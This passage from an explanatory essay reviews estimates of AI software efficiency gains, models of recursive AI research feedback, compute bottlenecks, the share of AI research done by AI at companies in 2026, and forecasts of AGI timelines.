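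The best fit was a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold saving per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even at this pace, better methods contributed less to the models' progress than growth in computing power did.

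Comparing two models gives a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and beat the original GPT-4 on most tests. By this comparison, the computation needed for GPT-4's level of performance fell about sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8-fold a year. The true figure could be higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, or lower, if it learned partly from text that stronger models had written.

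### One program, 60,000 times faster

Outside AI, the classic example of a software gain is much more dramatic. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, wrote a program that multiplies two grids of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers. Their first version, in the popular language Python, took about seven hours. They then improved it in four ways on the same 18-core computer:

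1. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, made it 47 times faster.
2. Dividing the work among the cores made it another 8 times faster.
3. Reordering the work, so that the program reused numbers while they were still in the cache, gave a factor of 18.
4. Using instructions that handle several numbers at once gave a factor of 9.

Together these multiply to about 60,000, and the last version took 0.4 seconds.

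A programmer can get this speedup only once. All the versions performed the same multiplications and additions, but the early ones left most of the processor idle. The last version ran at about 40% of the machine's peak speed, so even a perfect program would be only 2.5 times faster. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* therefore predicts that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

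AI companies have already done most of this work. In large training runs with 16-bit numbers, their chips typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, which leaves room for only a two- or threefold gain. That gain would not count as algorithmic efficiency, which is measured by the number of operations required, regardless of how fast a chip performs them.

Some methods outside AI save operations, but at very different rates. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a comparison of programs for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Between about 2001 and 2020, better methods made these programs 9 times faster, and 50 times faster on harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, while better hardware made them 20 times faster. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, 30–43% had improved faster than Moore's law on problems of moderate size,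 while many had not improved at all. So there is no general law of software progress to extrapolate, and the threefold rate describes only recent progress in AI.

### Why the estimates disagree

Later estimates for AI range from almost nothing to 60-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. Such scores also reflect post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The saving per year is

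e^(Δb/k),

where Δb is the yearly rise in the score that computation doesn't explain, and k measures how much the score rises with computation. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, the saving is about sixfold.

The result depends heavily on k, because the less extra computation seems to raise the score, the more of the improvement the researchers attribute to better methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with only four models in each. Two families imply a four- to fivefold saving, and the third implies a 20-fold saving. Including the statistical error, the estimates range from no saving to a 50-fold saving.

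A central estimate of sixfold a year is still plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining are worth a further threefold a year. Multiplying this by the threefold saving in pretraining gives ninefold a year, which is not far from sixfold given the uncertainty.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It estimates how quickly the training computation needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training computation than any before. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following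 year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Catching up is easier than reaching a capability for the first time. A later developer can train on a stronger model's answers and may tune its own model to tests now in common use. The newest models are also more likely to have been trained in reasoning, which raises their scores.

Software for the most advanced models cannot be improving 60-fold a year. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, the best score rises by about 0.55 a year. Training computation grows about fivefold a year, which should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to the score. A 60-fold software gain would add another 0.69, bringing the yearly rise to 0.96, far above the observed 0.55. Forecasts of a singularity depend on new capabilities, so the lower estimates of software progress are the relevant ones.

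### Cheaper to train or cheaper to use?

Better methods can reduce the cost of training a model, which a company pays once, or the cost of using it, which someone pays for every answer. Lower training costs could let developers create AGI sooner, and lower usage costs could let them run more copies of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price of using AI at a fixed level of performance, depending on the test and the score. Part of each fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes most of these effects by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about threefold a year.

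That is close to the estimate for training, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of use to distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, so better small models depend partly on developers building better large ones.

Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it for much longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the computation needed to run a model tenfold requires 10 to 100 times more computation in training. Reasoning models instead use more computation per answer, because they write out long working first. One estimate treats this as equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. A forecaster therefore can't simply multiply the savings in training and in use.

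Tadepalli pools four estimates, with half the weight on the price of use and the rest on training. The result is 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | – | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Training the most capable models |
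| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) | Training to reach an existing capability, 2023–2025 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | – | Use of open-weight models, 2024–2025 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Weighted average of training and use |

### Would software slow down if hardware did?

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, some apparent software progress comes from buying more hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of two at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

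This happens when error falls faster with computation under the new method than under the old one. Suppose that with computation C, the old method's error is proportional to C^(−a) and the new method's to C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the new method, the old one needs computation proportional to C^(b/a), so the new method's advantage grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, every 100,000-fold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by ten.

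In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether real methods behave like this. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The measured figure was 7.9, because several of the improvements overlapped.

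They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017's training runs. By contrast, the newer components of the Transformer gave roughly the same saving at every size.

For 2023, when the typical notable model took about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

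| Source of the gain | Factor | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | No |

So 88% of the gain, counted in doublings, came from two changes whose value rises with scale. A developer still using 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. The measured rate also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger modern Transformers that improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which its advantage is always twofold.

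The largest test model had only 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the factor of 352 a lot. The researchers also ran no experiments on data quality, and they left out reasoning and everything invented since 2023. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for the same period. The basic finding is still fairly convincing, because the Transformer's advantage grew within the range they measured.

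If computing power stopped growing, the value of existing scale-dependent methods would stop growing too. New methods would also be harder to find, because a method that works well only at large scale may look useless in a small test, and researchers need big experiments to recognise it. Tadepalli reports two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research computing, which is high when researchers can easily replace computing and zero when they can't replace it at all. The estimate was 2.58 when it counted all research computing, but about zero when it counted only experiments at the largest scale. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

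But software could keep improving without hardware growth. If computing power had stayed at its 2017 level, switching to the Transformer would still have cut the computation needed by a factor of 77. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that one invention is equivalent to efficiency doubling every 21 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. Its advantage was also visible in small experiments, though they greatly understated it.

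The effect of frozen hardware thus depends on which gains would survive:

| Software gains that survive | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, at 3× a year | 200% | 7.6 months |
| One invention like the Transformer every 11 years | 48% | 21 months |
| Only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale | 9% | 8 years |

Effective compute in training now grows about 15-fold a year, fivefold from computation and threefold from methods, so it doubles roughly every three months. Even in the best case, frozen hardware would make the doubling time two and a half times as long. The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody invents another major design. Hardware is also more likely to slow down than to freeze.

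### How much room is left?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude through better software, 6 through better chip technology and 5 through more chip production on Earth, for a total of 23.

The two hardware figures are much larger than companies are likely to achieve within a few decades. Conventional silicon can supply only about two of the six orders of magnitude in chip technology, and the other four would require chips close to the Landauer limit. The five orders in production depend on AI's share of electricity rising 100-fold and solar power multiplying the world's energy supply by 3,000. If AI took 10% of a supply that had doubled by 2050, the increase would be only about 34-fold, or one and a half orders. Chips and production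 together would then supply three and a half orders, compared with Forethought's eleven.

Software therefore accounts for most of the room that a forecaster could hope to use. Forethought's reasoning has four steps:

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. This matches a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years.
2. GPT-6 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
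3. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 learns about 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. That leaves at least five orders of magnitude for improvement.
4. The brain is not the limit. People spend little of their lives studying, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution had to work with living cells. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders for this, which gives 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

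The second step now looks doubtful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and no published figure confirms that training it took 10²⁹ FLOP. If training computation had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by then and would reach 10²⁹ only in 2028. The largest AI data centre could perform about the same 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If training GPT-6 took roughly that much, the gap between it and a person is 3.7 orders of magnitude instead of five, and the estimate for software falls from 12 orders to 10.7.

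The figure for human learning is much less certain. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years, so the result could shift by two orders of magnitude in either direction. If the brain instead performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimates, the same 30 years would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and GPT-6 would already be learning more efficiently than a person. The comparison is also imprecise, because a language model learns far more facts than anyone could, while a person needs far less text to learn to reason. Forethought accepts that GPT-6's operations might be more or less useful than the brain's.

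The fourth step has the least evidence, although it supplies more than half of the total. Nobody has built a system that learns even ten times as efficiently as a person in general, so the estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain is a guess. There are good reasons to expect some gain, but they don't show whether it would be a factor of 100 or ten billion.

At threefold a year, one order of magnitude takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. Twelve orders of magnitude would therefore last about 25 years. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

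| Human lifetime (FLOP) | GPT-6 (FLOP) | Orders gained beyond the brain | Total room (orders) | Years at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁹ | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 7 | 10.7 | 22 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 0 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 10²² | 10²⁹ | 10 | 17 | 36 |

At the 2.1-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues' total implies, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take about 37 years. Someone aged 30 in 2026 would be 55 when the room for improvement ran out at the faster rate and 67 at the slower one. These periods assume a constant pace, but progress would probably slow earlier as the easier improvements were used up, unless AI systems took over much of the research.

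## Could AI that does AI research make progress run away?

If AI systems did the research that improves AI software, progress could speed itself up without smaller transistors or more chips. It would run away only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, and published estimates disagree on whether that would happen. By autumn 2026, AI did a large and growing share of the work at leading AI companies, but progress had not run away.

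### A model of the feedback loop

Most recent work adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, measured by how much an AI system gets done with a fixed amount of computation. R is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is how fast software improves.

The exponent λ allows for wasted effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because some of the researchers try the same ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a research team of fixed size improves software by a smaller percentage each year.

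Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to software research. It is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. If AI does it, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. If r is 1.2, doubling the total research makes software 2.3 times as efficient, so the workforce more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, it makes software only 1.7 times as efficient. The workforce still grows, but too slowly to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

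Good's argument left open whether each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement. For software, that depends on the value of r. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 21 months | 10 years |

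Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At r = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after 3.9 years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. At r = 1 growth is an ordinary exponential. Even at r = 0.8 the loop greatly speeds up progress compared with a human team of fixed size working without AI, which would need 511 years for the same ten doublings because each would take twice as long as the one before.

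r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but the ten doublings take 3.7 years instead of 2.9.

### What a ceiling changes

Software can't improve for ever. We can include this limit by multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − A/K), where K is the highest level software can reach. This factor is close to 1 while A is much smaller than K, and falls to zero as A approaches K.

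The lowest estimate of how much more efficient software can become is about 5,000-fold, which assumes that AI can never learn more efficiently than a person. With that ceiling and r = 1.2, the first ten doublings take only about three weeks longer than they would with no ceiling. Growth accelerates until software is about 830 times as efficient as at the start, then slows and levels off.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives conditions under which limits on power and memory bandwidth rule out infinite growth. But finite growth could still be hard for people to follow, as a 1,000-fold improvement in three years would be. A limit would prevent an explosion only if it were close. If software had just a tenfold improvement left, for example, progress would level off after about three doublings. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow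 well before any singularity, though they say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

### What is r?

Researchers estimate r from the past, when people did nearly all the work. If research input and software efficiency both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

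He also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues based theirs on computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill based theirs on language models and computer vision. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares several fields and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how large such an explosion would be.

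| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of using language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several fields |

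Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, r is about 2.1. If we count only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, efficiency improves by about 9% a year and r is 0.1.

Research input is just as hard to measure. Tadepalli counts staff, but AI companies have also bought far more computing for experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging the growth of all inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. They cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. If computing for research grew at that rate and made up the other two thirds of the cost,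 research input grew about threefold a year and Tadepalli's r falls to 0.85.

The periods don't match either. Tadepalli's staff figure mostly covers the years since late 2022, while his main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. The most anyone can say with confidence is that r is probably not far from 1, where a small error can reverse the answer.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

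In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would delay the singularity well beyond Kurzweil's 2045. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, they wrote, the more specialised knowledge and new theories they need, so each further step gets harder. Their argument assumed that AI researchers would have to understand human thought first. AI has since improved a lot without a theory of human thought, so the brake didn't slow it in the way they described.

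In the best-known measurements, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that the study also found diminishing returns in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

These findings are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Ideas already get harder to find in the model, and r is below 1 only if they get harder fast enough. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Chip progress still didn't run away, because denser chips did not automatically supply more chip researchers, whereas more efficient AI software could supply more AI researchers. But chips may have been an unusually favourable case, and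 the direct estimates of r for software are much lower than 5.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the claim of accelerating growth over many doublings needs strong evidence, which its supporters have not provided. He doubts the claim because ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

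The last point depends on the scale used to measure progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 400 points multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. The model avoids this ambiguity by measuring efficiency, which determines how many artificial researchers a company can run. But Ord says the model then describes a "labour explosion", which need not produce much smarter AI.

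Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Even if r is above 1 today, it would have to stay above 1 for ten doublings to produce the result in the first row of the table, and nobody has measured software research under those conditions.

AI systems doing research might also waste more effort than people do. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that companies will see more loss and repetition as they put more agents on a problem, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. In the model, this means a lower λ. The worry is reasonable, since copies of one system may tend to have the same ideas.

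### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If they can't do without those tests, extra artificial researchers would mostly wait for chips. How far they would have to wait depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing C and researchers L have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½C^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

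The table shows what happens if the number of researchers grows 1,000-fold and computing stays the same.

| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the source of the two conflicting estimates of σ that Tadepalli reports. It looks at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing per employee, which suggests that computing and employees substitute easily for each other and gives an estimate of 2.58. But models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full size became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such tests instead of raw computing, they found almost no substitution.

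The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, nine times as much as on final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the finding of almost no substitution could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

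A runaway in software alone is implausible if σ is below 1, because a fixed amount of computing power caps the research effort, however many artificial researchers there are. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for a runaway. If σ is 1, r must exceed one divided by the researchers' share of research costs. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than any central estimate in the table.

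More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers may need fewer experiments. This helps if small tests predict what will work in large models. The Transformer's history suggests they do so only partly. If large experiments are essential, AI research will still depend on the supply of chips, and the miniaturisation objection will apply to software too.

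### More researchers or more capable ones?

The basic model treats many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that by this logic, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does on the tasks it can handle, from capability, the share of research tasks it can handle at all.

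If AI could do half of the research tasks instantly, people could concentrate on the other half. Research could then go at most twice as fast, assuming that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be tenfold. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks (σ = 0.61), which raises the two limits to about 6-fold and 370-fold. However efficient AI becomes, such a limit rises only if AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. But that isn't enough by itself, because a fixed number of artificial researchers would be spread over more tasks.

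In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. For capability he uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes half of the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that AI could not do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

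Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied his inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing for experiments, which could prevent one. It also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

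Uneven ability could also produce a short burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half of the computation, eliminating the computation for one would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with redesigning the models. AI might then become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work, so runaway progress inside AI companies might change little outside them.

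### How short can one round of research be?

Ord argues that equations like Jones's make a singularity look too easy, because they treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

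Suppose capability starts at 1 and each one-year round adds the square of the current level. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It never reaches infinity, although the continuous version of this rule does after one year. The speed explosion that Chalmers describes also reaches infinity, because its rounds start at two years and keep halving.

Ord thinks the rounds very likely have some minimum length. If no round in Chalmers's example could be shorter than three months, speed would double four times in the first 3.75 years and then four times a year. It would never become infinite, but after ten years it would still be about 500 million times the starting level. A minimum length therefore rules out a mathematical singularity much more easily than it rules out the kind of change Vinge or Kurzweil had in mind. Ord adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no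 explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year.

He also warns that a few years of measurements can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how the process behaves all the way up. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would look explosive, but even if the pattern continued for ever, it would not reach infinity at any date.

### What if r is a little below 1?

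The loop can still matter a lot if r is below 1, as long as computing power keeps growing. More chips run more artificial researchers, and the loop multiplies the effect. If AI does all the research and experiments aren't a bottleneck, software efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. That is four times as fast at r = 0.8 and equally fast at r = 0.5.

The end of transistor shrinking would then slow software as well. Suppose AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, computing power would double about every 19 months and, at r = 0.8, software efficiency would double about every five months. If chips stopped improving, those doubling times would rise to about 23 years and six years. With r above 1, software could accelerate even if computing power stood still, as long as experiments didn't hold it back.

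Hardware also keeps growing in William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI's contribution rivalled that of people, and they expect this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

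A richer economy could pay for still more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this effect together with research in several industries that help one another. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when that would happen. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a related calculation finds that the threshold for explosive growth is automating only 13% of tasks, but it assumes that the tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and find that automation has to spread to new tasks quickly to overcome them.

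### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI cost close to nothing per day in February and roughly $600 per day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. Anthropic says that an AI able to build its own successor does not exist yet and is "not inevitable".

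In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. The company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. The share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

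Despite this rise, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, perhaps because the possible gain from automating the 26% was limited. If the 26% had taken no human time, and AI had helped with nothing else, staff could have moved to the other 74% and done about 1.35 times as much research. If tasks can substitute for one another as Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 2.2 times. The real gain from that work was probably smaller, because people still had to supervise it.

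The index also provides a rough check on Tadepalli's figure for capability. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter, whereas his calculation from METR's tests implies a fall of about 70% in the share that only people can do. Putting the slower rate into his formula lowers the return on capability from 3.45 to about 0.8, too low for an explosion. This check uses only two measurements from one company, and Claude may have been able to lead more work than Anthropic gave it. Still, it suggests that AI takes over real research more slowly than its success on tests implies.

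The quality of AI-run research is harder to judge than the quantity. In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. These cases suggest that in mid-2026 AI could carry out experiments better than it could judge the value of the results. But two cases are too few to give a success rate, and companies have released stronger models since.

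The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026. In his reading, the company's results on its own real research tasks were not improving, even though its models were improving on other tests. Some AI contributions have been useful but small. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%.

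Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They find that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is well short of the threshold, because over ten points 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. But they think the gain per point has been rising.

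Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call this calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, found no figures on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers.

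## What do forecasters expect now, and has a singularity begun?

Most recent forecasts of AGI centre on dates between about 2030 and the 2050s, and they differ partly because they define AGI differently. AI researchers have split about evenly on whether an intelligence explosion would follow. In 2026 several technology executives said the singularity had begun. By December AI had probably started to speed up AI research, but the evidence did not show a singularity in any of the word's three meanings.

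### Forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, invites volunteers to predict the coming year. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes results from the previous round.

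| Source | Event | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour | AI experts and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100. If it happens, the median year is 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
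| AI Impacts | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a maths exam, and learns a difficult video game | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
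| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Volunteers, survey on 2025 | Median of 2030 |

The two AI Impacts questions ought to have similar answers. An occupation is a set of tasks, so an AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Yet researchers asked about tasks gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave one only by 2116. Someone aged 30 in 2026 could expect to be alive at the first date but would be 120 at the second. Wording alone moved the forecast by 69 years, so none of these dates should be treated as accurate to the nearest decade.

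The other differences are easier to explain. The second Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble the car, so slow progress in robotics would delay that date even if AI did all office work. The AI Futures forecasters are volunteers, and people who spend their free time predicting AI probably expect more from it than most people do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. It finds that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years and that none of the groups is especially reliable.

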